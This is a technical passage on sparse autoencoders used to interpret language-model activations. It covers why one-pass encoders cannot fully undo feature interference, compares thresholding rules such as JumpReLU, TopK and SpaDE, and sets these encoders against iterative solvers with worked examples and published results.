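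The three directions at 120 degrees show the consequence. Set $\lambda = 0$. For $x = d_1$ the readouts are $1$, $-0.5$ and $-0.5$, and the encoder returns $(1, 0, 0)$, which is exactly right. For $x = d_1 + d_2$ they are $0.5$, $0.5$ and $-1$, and the encoder returns

$$(0.5,\; 0.5,\; 0).$$

The support is right, but the coefficients and the reconstruction are half what they should be. More steps of the same size would raise the two coefficients to 0.75, then 0.875, and so on toward 1. Doubling the encoder's weights would also correct this case, but then an input of $d_1$ alone would get a coefficient of 2 instead of 1.

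The amortisation gap measures this loss. It is the objective at the encoder's code minus the minimum for the same activation and dictionary. With $\lambda = 0.05$ and the objective $F$ from the previous section, the encoder returns $(0.95, 0, 0)$ for $x = d_1$, which is the minimiser, so the gap is zero. For $x = d_1 + d_2$ it returns $(0.45, 0.45, 0)$, where $F$ is 0.196. The minimum is 0.095, so the gap is 0.101. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap disappears only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for every activation. Training can improve on $D^\top$, but O'Neill and colleagues prove that it cannot always close the gap, even where sparse recovery is possible.

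### What training can change

One thing training can change is the encoder bias. Suppose that ISTA started from some fixed code $c$ instead of zero. Its first step would give

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\eta D^\top x + (I - \eta D^\top D)\,c - \eta\lambda\right),$$

and everything after $\eta D^\top x$ is the same for every activation, so a learned bias can take its place. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) uses this to connect SAEs with learned ISTA, or LISTA, a network that Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun proposed in 2010. LISTA runs a fixed number of ISTA-like steps with matrices learned separately for each step. In its two-layer form, with non-negative codes and a learned starting code that all inputs share, it has the same form as an SAE. The bias can thus correct for the interference that a typical activation would produce, but not for the interference in the activation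 at hand.

Training can also move the rows of $W$ away from the columns of $D$. Suppose the dictionary is $e_1 = (1, 0)$, $e_2 = (0, 1)$, $e_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$. If the encoder's row for the first feature is $e_1$ itself, the readout is 0.6 whenever $e_3$ is active alone. The row $(1, -0.75)$, which is tilted away from $e_3$, still gives a readout of 1 for $e_1$ but gives 0 for $e_3$.

When $e_1$ and $e_2$ are both active, the tilted row gives 0.25, whereas the old row gave the correct value of 1. The tilted row is also 1.25 times as long, so it amplifies noise by that factor. The tilt is still worthwhile if $e_3$ often occurs without $e_1$, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ seldom occur together. This tradeoff doesn't arise with a solver, because it can use a different vector to read $e_1$ for each support. An encoder has only one row per feature, so training can only find the row that works best on average.

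In trained SAEs, encoder rows do tilt away from their dictionary directions. Bricken and colleagues found three features for different kinds of base64 text, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The three features have similar encoder rows, but the rows point further apart than the dictionary directions do. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda trained an SAE on another one-layer model and described it in a comment published with their results. The median cosine similarity between a feature's encoder row and its dictionary direction was only 0.5, or an angle of 60 degrees. However, more than half the features in Nanda's SAE almost never fired, and those features had nearly the same encoder row as one another but different dictionary directions. If the median includes them, it probably overstates how far the rows of useful features tilt.

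### Other thresholding rules

The readouts after the bias, $p = W(x - b_d) + b_e$, are usually called pre-activations. In a ReLU encoder, a negative bias that keeps false features inactive also lowers the coefficients of active ones. With the same dictionary and $x = e_3$, an encoder with rows $e_1, e_2, e_3$ and no bias has pre-activations of 0.6, 0.8 and 1. A bias of $-0.8$ on every feature sets the two false features to zero, but it also reduces the true coefficient from 1 to 0.2. The L1 penalty adds to the problem because it directly rewards small coefficients.

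Gated SAEs separate the two jobs. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, give the encoder one path that determines which features are active and another that estimates their coefficients. The L1 penalty applies only to the first path. The two paths share their weight vectors and differ only in scale and bias, so the encoder as a whole is equivalent to a single linear readout followed by the rule

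$$a_i = \begin{cases} p_i & \text{if } p_i > \theta_i, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

which is known as JumpReLU. With a threshold of 0.9, this rule returns $(0, 0, 1)$ in the example above.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured shrinkage with a score that equals 1 when reconstructions have the right size on average and falls below 1 when they are systematically too small. Gated SAEs scored about 1. ReLU SAEs scored below 1, and their scores fell as the penalty increased. In typical settings, Gated SAEs also needed about half as many active features for comparable reconstruction. Each Gated SAE training step takes 50% more computation because the gating path needs an extra loss term, but this advantage in sparsity remained when the ReLU SAEs had dictionaries 50% larger to compensate. Raters who did not know which method produced each feature found features from the two methods about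 equally interpretable.

JumpReLU SAEs use the same rule but train the thresholds directly. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) replace the L1 penalty with $\lambda$ times the number of active features. This avoids shrinkage but makes the thresholds hard to train by gradient descent, because a tiny change in a threshold leaves the loss unchanged for almost any single activation. The average loss over many activations does change, because a few have pre-activations right at the threshold. For those few, raising the threshold removes the feature, which increases the reconstruction error but lowers the penalty by $\lambda$. Training estimates the net effect from activations whose pre-activations lie within a narrow window around the threshold. On Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google, JumpReLU SAEs with about 131,000 features reconstructed activations more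 accurately than Gated SAEs at every level of sparsity, and at least as accurately as a third design, TopK.

A TopK encoder keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active features in advance, and the training loss is just the squared error. To test for shrinkage, Gao and colleagues kept the support chosen by each trained encoder and re-optimised the nonzero coefficients for reconstruction. This raised the coefficients of ReLU SAEs on average, but not those of TopK SAEs. Reconstruction improved noticeably for both, so TopK coefficients can still be wrong for individual activations even though they are not too small on average. The refit closed only part of the gap between the two designs, which suggests that TopK SAEs also have better supports or better dictionaries.

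Gao and colleagues point out that using exactly $k$ features for every token is probably not ideal. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, fix only the average number of active features over a batch, so the number can vary between tokens. Their method performed better than TopK on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, and about as well as JumpReLU.

All these alternatives remove the systematic shrinkage, but none adds explaining away, because they all start from the same uncorrected readouts. In the triangle example, an encoder with rows $d_1, d_2, d_3$ maps $x = d_1 + d_2$ to $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ instead of $(1, 1, 0)$, whether it uses TopK with $k = 2$ or JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.3. The coefficients are too small because each feature interferes with the other's readout, not because a penalty shrinks them.

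The encoder can also get the support wrong. In the second dictionary, a JumpReLU threshold of 0.9 gave the right answer for $e_3$, but for $2e_3$ the pre-activations are 1.2, 1.6 and 2, so all three features pass. The solver with $\lambda = 0.05$ returns $(0, 0, 1.95)$. TopK with $k = 1$ handles both activations correctly, but with $k = 2$ it returns $(0, 0.8, 1)$ for $e_3$. TopK makes features compete, but it ranks them by pre-activations computed before any feature is selected. Matching pursuit would subtract $e_3$ after selecting it, leaving a residual of zero.

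### Which concepts an encoder can pick out

The thresholding rule also limits the sets of activations on which a feature can fire. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, treat it as a projection, which returns the nearest code in some permitted set $\mathcal{S}$:

$$a = \arg\min_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \|p - s\|^2 .$$

For ReLU, $\mathcal{S}$ contains all non-negative codes. For TopK, it contains the non-negative codes with at most $k$ nonzero entries. JumpReLU combines two projections by adding a shifted ReLU to a scaled step function, where the step function is a projection onto codes of zeros and ones. A solver minimises $\|x - Da\|^2$, a distance between activations, whereas the encoder minimises a distance between codes, which has no term for the overlap between dictionary directions.

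Hindupur and colleagues then ask where in activation space each feature is active. With ReLU or JumpReLU, a feature is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, so it can match a concept exactly only if such a boundary separates that concept's activations from all the others. With TopK, multiplying $x - b_d$ by a positive number does not change which readouts are largest, so the region where a feature is active consists of cones with their tips at $b_d$. TopK can therefore separate concepts by angle but not by distance along the same direction. TopK also gives every concept the same number of active features, even if some concepts vary in many more dimensions than others.

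Their alternative, SpaDE, replaces the dot products with squared distances to learned points $w_i$, called prototypes. It multiplies the distances by $-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is now a learned scale, and projects the result onto the non-negative codes whose entries sum to 1. If the squared distances from an activation to three prototypes are 0, 1 and 4, the code is $(1, 0, 0)$ for $\lambda = 1$ and $(0.75, 0.25, 0)$ for $\lambda = 0.5$. So the number of active features can vary, and each feature is active only near its prototype.

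They first compared the four encoders on six clusters of points in a plane, each standing for one concept. The clusters are 60 degrees apart and lie alternately at distances 1 and 3 from the origin. The three outer clusters form a triangle whose sides are 1.5 from the origin, so the inner clusters lie inside it, and a straight line cannot cut off an inner cluster without including an outer one. The score was F1, which combines the share of a feature's activations that belong to the concept with the share of the concept that the feature covers. ReLU and JumpReLU features scored 1 on an outer cluster but no more than 0.5 on an inner one, which is the score of a feature that fires on the whole cluster and on two others of equal size. TopK did rather poorly on both, while SpaDE's best features scored 1 on both. All four designs reached similar reconstruction errors, so comparing those errors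 would not have revealed the difference.

A second experiment used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, which varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's dimension. The other three encoders reached that level for nearly all clusters at most settings, because they could use more features where the data required them.

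SpaDE also did better on neural networks. In a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, it had features that matched parts of speech perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower. The comparison gave the older designs an advantage, because Hindupur and colleagues tried those at a range of settings and reported the best results, but took SpaDE's settings from the synthetic experiments. On DINOv2, an image model, SpaDE had the highest-scoring features for all ten object classes, with perfect scores for a few, including French horns and gas pumps.

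These concepts are all mutually exclusive, as Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge. Each word in their grammar has one part of speech, and each picture in their data belongs to one class. SpaDE has no evident advantage in superposition, where activations are sums of several features. Because its coefficients sum to 1, a second feature can become active only if the first one's coefficient falls. With prototypes at $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ and $\lambda = 1$, SpaDE returns $(1, 0, 0)$ for $d_1$ and $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ for $d_1 + d_2$, the same codes as the simple ReLU encoder. The experiments are good evidence that the choice of encoder affects which concepts an SAE can isolate, but weaker evidence that SpaDE would find better features in a language model, where many features may be active on each token.

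### The cost of one pass and of a hundred steps

The main argument for a one-pass encoder is that it takes far less computation than an iterative method. Some of the SAEs that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small had 131,072 features for activations of 768 numbers. At this size, one encoder pass takes $MN$ multiplications, about 100 million, while a hundred iterations of ISTA or FISTA take between 10 and 20 billion.

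The ratio is smaller during training, because an SAE also has to run its decoder and compute gradients. Training an SAE takes about $5MN$ multiplications per activation if the software does not exploit sparsity. With a hundred iterations per activation, sparse coding needs $100MN$ to $200MN$ for the code and about $2MN$ for the dictionary update. On the 8 billion activations that Bricken and colleagues used, a processor doing $10^{14}$ multiplications per second would take about 11 hours to train an SAE of this size and 9 to 19 days to do the sparse coding.

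Some methods reduce the solver's computation, but they have limits at this scale. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that computing $I - \eta D^\top D$ in advance reduces each ISTA iteration to a single matrix multiplication and a threshold. This matrix has $N^2$ entries, about 17 billion for 131,072 features, compared with 100 million in the dictionary itself, so the method suits small dictionaries. They also report that LISTA can match FISTA's solutions with 10 to 20 learned steps instead of more than a hundred, but in its standard form each step has its own $N \times N$ matrix. Autoencoders that use matching pursuit as their encoder avoid such matrices, but according to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) they take substantially longer to train than one-pass designs.

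The solver's extra computing time matters much less once a dictionary exists. Finding codes for a million activations on the same processor would take about one second with the encoder and two or three minutes with a hundred solver steps. An analyst can therefore train an SAE for its dictionary and then use a solver in place of its encoder.

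## What a one-pass encoder cannot recover

A trained encoder can return a worse code than a solver for two reasons. Its form, one linear map and a threshold, may not allow the best code for every activation, and training may not have found the best weights for that form. The average amortisation gap is the sum of the two losses:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[F_{\text{best encoder}} - F_{\min}\big]}_{\text{due to the form}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[F_{\text{trained encoder}} - F_{\text{best encoder}}\big]}_{\text{due to training}} .$$

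Here $F_{\min}$ is the lowest value of the sparse coding objective for an activation, and the best encoder is the one-pass encoder with the lowest average objective. More data and longer training can reduce only the loss due to training.

For the three directions at 120 degrees, let $\lambda = 0.05$, and let each activation contain either one feature or two, with equal probability and always at strength 1. The encoder $\mathrm{ReLU}(c\,D^\top x)$ has an average gap of 0.041 when $c = 1$. The best choice, $c = 1.12$, reduces the gap by only about a tenth, to 0.036, because it gives coefficients that are too large for single features and too small for pairs.

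### The rank argument

A bias and freely chosen weights would reduce the gap further but cannot remove it. O'Neill and colleagues consider $N$ features in $M < N$ dimensions, with up to $K \ge 2$ active at once, under conditions that let a solver recover every code. They prove that no encoder made of one linear map and a ReLU can recover them all. Their proof covers encoders without a bias and codes of either sign, which the encoder has to recover up to sign. The same idea works for non-negative codes with a bias.

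Take an activation $x = Da + b_d$. The encoder's pre-activations are

$$p = W(x - b_d) + b_e = Ga + b_e, \qquad G = WD .$$

Feature $j$, when active at strength 1, changes the readout of feature $i$ by $G_{ij}$. Let $b_i$ be the $i$-th entry of $b_e$, and suppose the encoder returns the exact code whenever one or two features are active at strength 1.

1. If only feature $i$ is active, its readout must be 1, so $G_{ii} + b_i = 1$.
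2. If features $i$ and $j$ are both active, the readout of $i$ must still be 1, so $G_{ii} + G_{ij} + b_i = 1$. Subtracting the previous equation gives $G_{ij} = 0$. This holds for every pair, so $G$ is diagonal.
3. If only feature $j$ is active, the readout of $i$ is $G_{ij} + b_i = b_i$. The ReLU must turn it into zero, so $b_i \le 0$ and therefore $G_{ii} = 1 - b_i \ge 1$.

A diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal has rank $N$. But $G$ is the product of an $N \times M$ matrix and an $M \times N$ matrix, so its rank is at most $M$. Since $M < N$, no such encoder exists.

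The proof requires some inputs in which two features are active together. If features only ever occurred alone, negative entries in $G$ would cause no error, and the encoder $\mathrm{ReLU}(D^\top x)$ would be exact on the triangle. O'Neill and colleagues also assume the restricted isometry property, which the proof does not use. They include it because it guarantees that some method can recover the code, so the failure is due to the encoder. A similar argument covers JumpReLU and TopK, since both return the readout of a selected feature unchanged.

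On the triangle, an exact encoder would need a row $w_1$ whose output is unaffected by the other two features, so that $w_1 \cdot d_2 = w_1 \cdot d_3 = 0$. But $d_1 = -d_2 - d_3$, so $w_1 \cdot d_1$ would also be zero and the row could not detect its own feature. The best approximate encoder depends on the analyst's goal. With rows $\frac43 d_i$ and no bias, the encoder finds the right support when at most two features are active, but it returns 1.33 for a feature active alone and 0.67 for each feature in a pair. No other one-pass ReLU encoder that gets all these supports right has a smaller worst error.

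The three readouts of any encoder for this dictionary lie in a plane within the three-dimensional space of codes. The codes with at most two active features fill three faces of that space, one for each pair of features. A ReLU sets negative readouts to zero but leaves positive ones unchanged, so it cannot recover the codes on all three faces from readouts in one plane.

Replacing the ReLU with a more elaborate function would not solve the problem either. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* considers the case where each feature is either on or off and the activations have Gaussian noise. The ideal output for feature $i$ is then the probability that it is on, given $x$. If $d_i$ overlaps with another direction but is not parallel to it, no encoder of the form $f_i(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$, for any function $f_i$, gives this probability for every $x$.

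The case of two features shows why. With noise of variance 1 in each dimension, the log-odds that the first feature is on change with $x$ according to the gradient

$$d_1 + (q_1 - q_0)\, d_2 ,$$

where $q_1$ is the probability that the second feature is on if the first is on, and $q_0$ is the same probability if the first is off. If $x$ makes it obvious whether the second feature is on, the two probabilities are nearly equal and the gradient points along $d_1$. If $x$ leaves this uncertain, the gradient tilts away from $d_1$. The output of a one-pass encoder can only change along the fixed direction $w_1$, so it cannot follow the tilt. The result covers ReLU, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs, and BatchTopK once its threshold is fixed. It does not cover TopK, in which the activity of a feature depends on all the other readouts.

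These results concern exact recovery, and an encoder that is slightly wrong may still be good enough. An L1 solver is not exact either, because it shrinks the coefficients. Older results about autoencoders with one hidden layer, from Rangamani and coworkers in 2018 and Nguyen and coworkers in 2019, assume that the codes come from a random distribution and that the encoder's weights start close to the true dictionary. Under such assumptions, a ReLU encoder finds the right support with high probability. O'Neill and colleagues explain that their theorem does not contradict these results, because it rules out exact recovery of all codes, while the older results concern approximate recovery of most of them. An encoder's usefulness for interpreting a network depends on how large its errors are on the codes that actually occur.

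### How much interference to expect

The rank of $G$ also sets a minimum for the average interference. Suppose that every readout responds to its own feature with exactly 1, so that the diagonal of $G$ sums to $N$. For any matrix of rank at most $M$, the squares of all the entries add up to at least the square of the diagonal sum divided by $M$, which here is $N^2/M$. The diagonal accounts for $N$ of this, so the average square of the $N(N-1)$ remaining entries is at least

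$$\frac{N - M}{M(N - 1)} .$$

For the triangle this is $1/4$, the square of the overlaps of $-1/2$. When $N$ is much larger than $M$, it is close to $1/M$. The dot product of two random unit vectors in $M$ dimensions has mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{M}$, so random directions are already about as good as any arrangement by this measure when each feature is read along its own direction. Training can still improve on them by shifting interference onto pairs of features that rarely occur together.

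Random directions therefore give a reasonable estimate of typical interference. If $K$ features are active at strength 1 in $M$ dimensions, their contributions to another feature's readout have random signs and partly cancel, so the total has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{K/M}$. With 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions, this is 0.16. A threshold has to exclude every inactive feature, and among a million inactive readouts, the largest is about five standard deviations above zero, or 0.8. The lowest of the 100 active readouts is likely to be about 0.6, so no threshold separates the active features from the inactive ones perfectly.

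The errors are still modest for features of full strength. A threshold of 0.7 lets through about four of the million inactive features and misses about three of the 100 active ones. But a feature of strength 0.5 passes that threshold only 10% of the time, and one of strength 0.3 only about 0.5% of the time. A threshold of 0.4 would catch the feature of strength 0.5 about three times in four, but would also let through about 5,000 inactive features. A solver can do better because it subtracts the strong features before it looks for the weak ones.

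Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, proves a bound that agrees with this estimate. For random directions and coefficients no larger than 1, the probability that interference changes any of the $N$ readouts by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

$$2N \exp\!\left(-\frac{M\varepsilon^2}{2K}\right).$$

The exponent is that of a normal variable with standard deviation $\sqrt{K/M}$. Setting the bound equal to an acceptable failure probability $\delta$ gives the number of dimensions that suffices,

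$$M = \frac{2K}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta} .$$

If all active features have strength 1, an error below 0.5 is enough to identify exactly which features are active. For a million features with 100 active and a failure probability of 1%, the formula gives about 15,300 dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, the formula allows at most 26 active features. Vompa found that a normal approximation closely matched the failure rate in simulations of up to 4,096 features, with 2 to 24 active, when failures were rare.

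Vompa also explains why normalisation does not help. Many language models rescale their activations to a fixed length, but this multiplies the signal and the interference by the same factor.

Feature directions in real networks are not random, so interference between them can be more systematic. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and can have similar directions. When both features are present, the overlap raises both readouts and helps detection. In unusual combinations such as Christmas in July, the overlap is misleading because the Christmas feature still raises the readout for December.

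### Every code or typical codes

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, set a stricter requirement. They distinguish linear representation, in which $x$ is a weighted sum of feature directions, from linear accessibility, in which a fixed linear readout gives each feature's coefficient to within $\varepsilon$. They require this accuracy for *every* code with at most $K$ nonzero coefficients between $-1$ and 1. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, they prove that a number of dimensions of the order of

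$$K^2 \log N$$

is sufficient and that at least the order of

$$\frac{K^2}{\log K}\,\log\frac{N}{K}$$

is necessary. A network can therefore still store exponentially many linearly readable features as its width grows, but the number that can be active at once grows only roughly as the square root of the width.

The factor of $K^2$ comes from the worst case, in which all $K$ active features contribute to the same readout with the same sign. Interference typically grows only as $\sqrt{K}$, because the contributions partly cancel. To keep the total below $\varepsilon$ in the worst case, each overlap has to be below about $\varepsilon/K$. Random overlaps are about $1/\sqrt{M}$, so $M$ has to be on the order of $K^2/\varepsilon^2$, times a logarithmic factor so that the bound holds for every pair of features.

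This explains why $K^2 \log N$ dimensions are enough for random directions. To show that no cleverer arrangement needs far fewer, Garg and colleagues combine three facts:

- A theorem of Noga Alon states that a matrix with ones on its diagonal and small entries elsewhere has a high rank. If $M$ is too small, every group of $N/(4K+1)$ features must therefore contain a pair in which one feature changes the other's readout by more than $\varepsilon/K$.
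- By Turán's theorem on graphs, pairs that turn up in every such group must be numerous. Some feature's readout then has interference of this size from at least $2K$ others.
- At least $K$ of those $2K$ contributions have the same sign. A code with those $K$ features active shifts the readout by more than $\varepsilon$.

They also extend the lower bound to readouts with a bias and an increasing function such as ReLU, for features that are either on or off. An increasing function keeps readouts in the same order, so if its output separates the inputs with a feature from those without, a threshold on the original readout would too. Shi and colleagues point out that the bound does not apply to decoders that do further nonlinear computation.

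In the earlier example of a million features with 100 active, a nonlinear solver needed about 920 dimensions, with the unspecified constant set to 1. With the constant in the lower bound also set to 1, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that a linear readout needs about 20,000 dimensions, far more than the 4,096 in a typical language model's activations.

The figure of 20,000 is for recovering every possible code, including combinations of features that a network may never produce. The bound for real-valued coefficients also holds only for $\varepsilon$ above $\sqrt{5}\,K^{3/2}/\sqrt{N}$, which is 2.2 with these numbers. A readout that is always zero has an error of at most 1, so the bound does not rule out anything useful here. The version for on-off features requires $K < \sqrt{N}$, which these numbers satisfy, but its constant is also unspecified.

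The result of such a comparison can easily depend on the constants. For typical codes, Vompa's requirement grows as $K \log N$, which is about 1,400 when the constant is 1, but the full formula gave 15,300. The width of 4,096 lies between the two. The formulas show that linear readouts need more dimensions than solvers as more features become active, but they don't show whether linear readouts fail in a model of a given size.

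Garg and colleagues also construct an example in which the readouts are accurate even though each feature's readout vector is almost orthogonal to the feature's direction and all the feature directions are nearly parallel to one another. This requires long vectors, because if the readout vectors and feature directions all have lengths close to 1, each readout vector must nearly coincide with its feature's direction. An encoder row that differs from its dictionary direction is therefore not evidence of a mistake.

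### Tests with known codes

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on artificial activations, for which they knew the true codes. Their main setting has $N = 16$ features, $M = 8$ dimensions and exactly 3 active features, with coefficients drawn from a standard normal distribution. They scored each method with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each true feature with a learned one and averages the absolute correlations between them. A perfect score is 1. The MCC measures the quality of the codes when applied to coefficients and the quality of the dictionary when applied to directions.

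They compared the SAE with three alternatives. The first replaces the encoder with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has at least one hidden layer between the activation and the code. The second, inference-time optimisation, keeps the SAE's dictionary and improves the encoder's code by gradient steps on the L1 objective. The third is sparse coding.

The cleanest way to test the encoder's form is to train each encoder to predict the true codes, so that the dictionary plays no role. In this test, an MLP with 1,024 hidden units reached an MCC about 0.1 higher than the SAE encoder. Wider MLPs use more computation per training step but need fewer steps, and MLPs of every width needed about the same total computation to pass the SAE's final score. These more flexible encoders still reached an MCC of only about 0.6, which is far from perfect recovery.

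A larger run used 500,000 activations, with 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 20 active features. The MLPs' advantage was slightly greater, and all of them overtook the SAE at about $3 \times 10^{14}$ arithmetic operations. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that more dimensions create more opportunities for interference. By the estimate above, however, typical interference is smaller in the larger run ($\sqrt{K/M} = 0.32$) than in the small one (0.61). Alternatively, a good nonlinear decoder may have more to gain in the larger run, where the number of dimensions is 2.6 times $K\log(N/K)$, compared with 1.6 times in the small run.

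In another test, they held the dictionary fixed at its true values and trained the encoders only to reconstruct activations. The MLPs' MCC was almost 10% higher than the SAE's, and inference-time optimisation scored highest.

The ranking changed when both the codes and the dictionary were unknown, as they usually are. O'Neill and colleagues trained on 1,024 activations and tested on another 1,024. The codes from the SAE, the MLP and inference-time optimisation were about equally good, with the MLP slightly ahead, while sparse coding scored over 10% higher. Sparse coding used about as much total computation as an MLP with 256 hidden units. Sparse coding and the MLP also learned dictionaries that scored about 10% higher than the SAE's. Inference-time optimisation helped much less with the SAE's own dictionary than it had with the true one.

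They then varied $N$ and $M$, with 3 or 9 active features. Sparse coding produced better codes than the SAE in nearly every case, and the difference was largest where compressed sensing predicts that recovery is possible. The MLP and the SAE performed about equally, though the MLP was slightly better with more dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real language, sparse coding was still better, but by less.

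The comparison with sparse coding may overstate how much one-pass inference loses. Half of the coefficients drawn from a standard normal distribution are negative, and an encoder that ends in a ReLU cannot return negative numbers. Even if it recovered every positive coefficient perfectly and returned zero for every negative one, its correlation with the true codes would be only about 0.73. O'Neill and colleagues' versions of sparse coding and inference-time optimisation can return negative coefficients. The SAE encoder was also trained on only 1,024 activations when it had to learn everything itself, so some of its gap may be due to training. The MLP also ends in a ReLU, so its advantage in the test with known codes is better evidence that the SAE encoder's form limits what it can recover.

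O'Neill and colleagues used a simple gradient-based solver, which worked against sparse coding. Least angle regression, a classical algorithm for the L1 problem, gave much better codes and dictionaries. They did not test TopK or JumpReLU encoders, and adding a bias to the SAE made no significant difference. They also trained SAEs, MLPs and a sparse coding method on GPT-2 activations, for which there are no true codes to compare with.

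### How extra layers help

An MLP is not subject to the rank limit because it has a ReLU between two linear maps. In the triangle, the pre-activations $D^\top x$ for the three single features are

$$(1, -0.5, -0.5), \quad (-0.5, 1, -0.5), \quad (-0.5, -0.5, 1).$$

The three pre-activation vectors sum to zero, so they span only two dimensions. The ReLU turns them into $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, which span three. A second linear map acts on these outputs instead of on $x$, so the two dimensions of $x$ no longer limit its rank.

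For the triangle, one hidden layer is enough for exact recovery. Write $p_i = d_i \cdot x$. The coefficient of the first feature is

$$a_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(p_1 + \tfrac13\,|p_2 - p_3|\right),$$

and the formulas for the other two have the same form. If $x = s\,d_1 + t\,d_2$ with non-negative $s$ and $t$, then $p_1 = s - t/2$, because the second feature interferes with the readout of the first. But $|p_2 - p_3| = 3t/2$, so the correction adds back exactly $t/2$ and the result is $s$. For the third feature, the formula gives a value of $-\min(s, t)$ before the ReLU and zero after it.

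An MLP can compute this with six hidden units. Each absolute value is a sum of two ReLUs, $|z| = \mathrm{ReLU}(z) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$, and because the three readouts sum to zero, $p_1$ is one third of $(p_1 - p_2) + (p_1 - p_3)$. The hidden layer measures how strongly the other features are active, and the output layer uses this to correct the readout. A large dictionary has far more combinations of features to correct for. O'Neill and colleagues found that the MCC of their MLPs rose roughly in line with the number of hidden units, except for a slight drop at 512 units.

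LISTA builds the correction into its structure instead of leaving the network to discover it. Each step computes

$$a^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(Wx + S a^{(t)} + b\right).$$

ISTA is the special case $W = \eta D^\top$, $S = I - \eta D^\top D$ and $b = -\eta\lambda$. From the second step on, the off-diagonal entries of $S$ correct for the other active features. In the triangle with $\eta = 1$, these entries are $+1/2$. An active feature lowers the readouts of the other two, and the correction adds half its coefficient back to each.

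Vompa's IHT-SAE, named after iterative hard thresholding, adds such steps to a TopK encoder. It starts from the TopK code, compares the remaining error with every dictionary direction, adjusts all the coefficients together and again keeps only the $k$ largest. The steps reuse the dictionary and add only their step sizes as learned parameters, so they don't need a separate $N \times N$ matrix. On artificial activations with 1,024 features in 128 dimensions, the extra steps made the encoder better at identifying which features were active.

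The gains on real activations depended on the model. On CLIP, a model that relates images to text, 16 extra steps raised the share of variance the SAE explained from 0.70 to 0.76. On the language model Qwen3-4B, all the encoders explained over 99.8% of the variance. To see how much useful information the reconstructions lost, Vompa substituted them for the language model's activations and measured the increase in prediction loss. The loss rose by 0.100 for plain TopK, 0.098 after four extra steps and 0.132 after 16, but only 0.041 for an SAE with matching pursuit as its encoder. Vompa attributes the difference to a few very large coefficients in the language model, which matching pursuit can subtract before finding smaller ones.

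*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* uses no trained encoder. Its method, BeFOND, is a form of sparse coding that estimates the probability that each feature is on and updates these estimates repeatedly for each activation. A feature that is probably on lowers the probabilities of features whose directions overlap positively with its own. BeFOND also scales the dictionary updates so that a feature's rarity does not slow its learning.

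On artificial activations with known features, BeFOND's dictionary had a higher MCC than the one-pass SAEs' dictionaries at every level of superposition tested, and its lead grew as the same features were packed into fewer dimensions. Removing the interactions between features made the dictionary worse, especially at high overlap. Restoring only the interactions that suppress other features recovered much of the lost accuracy, while restoring only those that reinforce them activated nearly the whole dictionary without a comparable benefit. This is direct evidence that explaining away matters and that better codes during training can lead to a better dictionary.

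On activations from Gemma 2 2B, BeFOND with 524,000 features scored 0.827 on RAVEL, a test of whether an analyst can change one attribute that a model represents without disturbing others. The best one-pass SAE trained on the same 50 million tokens, a BatchTopK model, scored 0.748. When a classifier could use only one feature to detect a concept, its accuracy was 78.9% with BeFOND and 77.4% with the best of those SAEs.

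Iterative inference alone does not explain these results. A simpler method updates its codes repeatedly but learns its dictionary with Adam, a standard optimiser. On the same activations, it scored 0.685 on RAVEL and 75.1% with a single feature, below the one-pass SAEs on both tests.

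## Whether the encoder or the dictionary is at fault

An experimenter can find out whether an SAE's errors come from its encoder or its dictionary by changing one and keeping the other. Replacing the encoder with a solver that uses the SAE's own dictionary (inference-time optimisation) measures how much the encoder loses. In artificial data, where the true dictionary is known, the experimenter can then give the same solver that dictionary to measure how much the learned one loses.

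### Changing one part at a time

Coates and Ng (2011), in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, ran an early version of this test in image recognition. They varied the method for learning the dictionary separately from the method for encoding new images with it. A dictionary of randomly chosen training examples worked as well as a learned one, and the choice of encoder mattered more. A good encoder could be as simple as a single feed-forward non-linearity. However, they measured how well a classifier recognised images from the resulting codes. A classifier can combine many dictionary elements, so no single element has to mean anything. Interpreting a network requires the individual directions to be right, so a random dictionary would be useless for that purpose.

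The result of such a test can depend on which part changes first. Take the three directions at 120 degrees as the true dictionary and the four directions along the axes, $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, as a wrong one. For $x = d_1 + d_2$, the simple encoder $\mathrm{ReLU}(D^\top x)$ and a solver that finds the exact code with the smallest L1 norm give:

| Dictionary | One-pass encoder | Solver |
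|---|---|---|
| Three true directions | $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$, squared error 0.25 | $(1, 1, 0)$, no error |
| Four axis directions | $(0.5, 0, 0.87, 0)$, no error | $(0.5, 0, 0.87, 0)$, no error |

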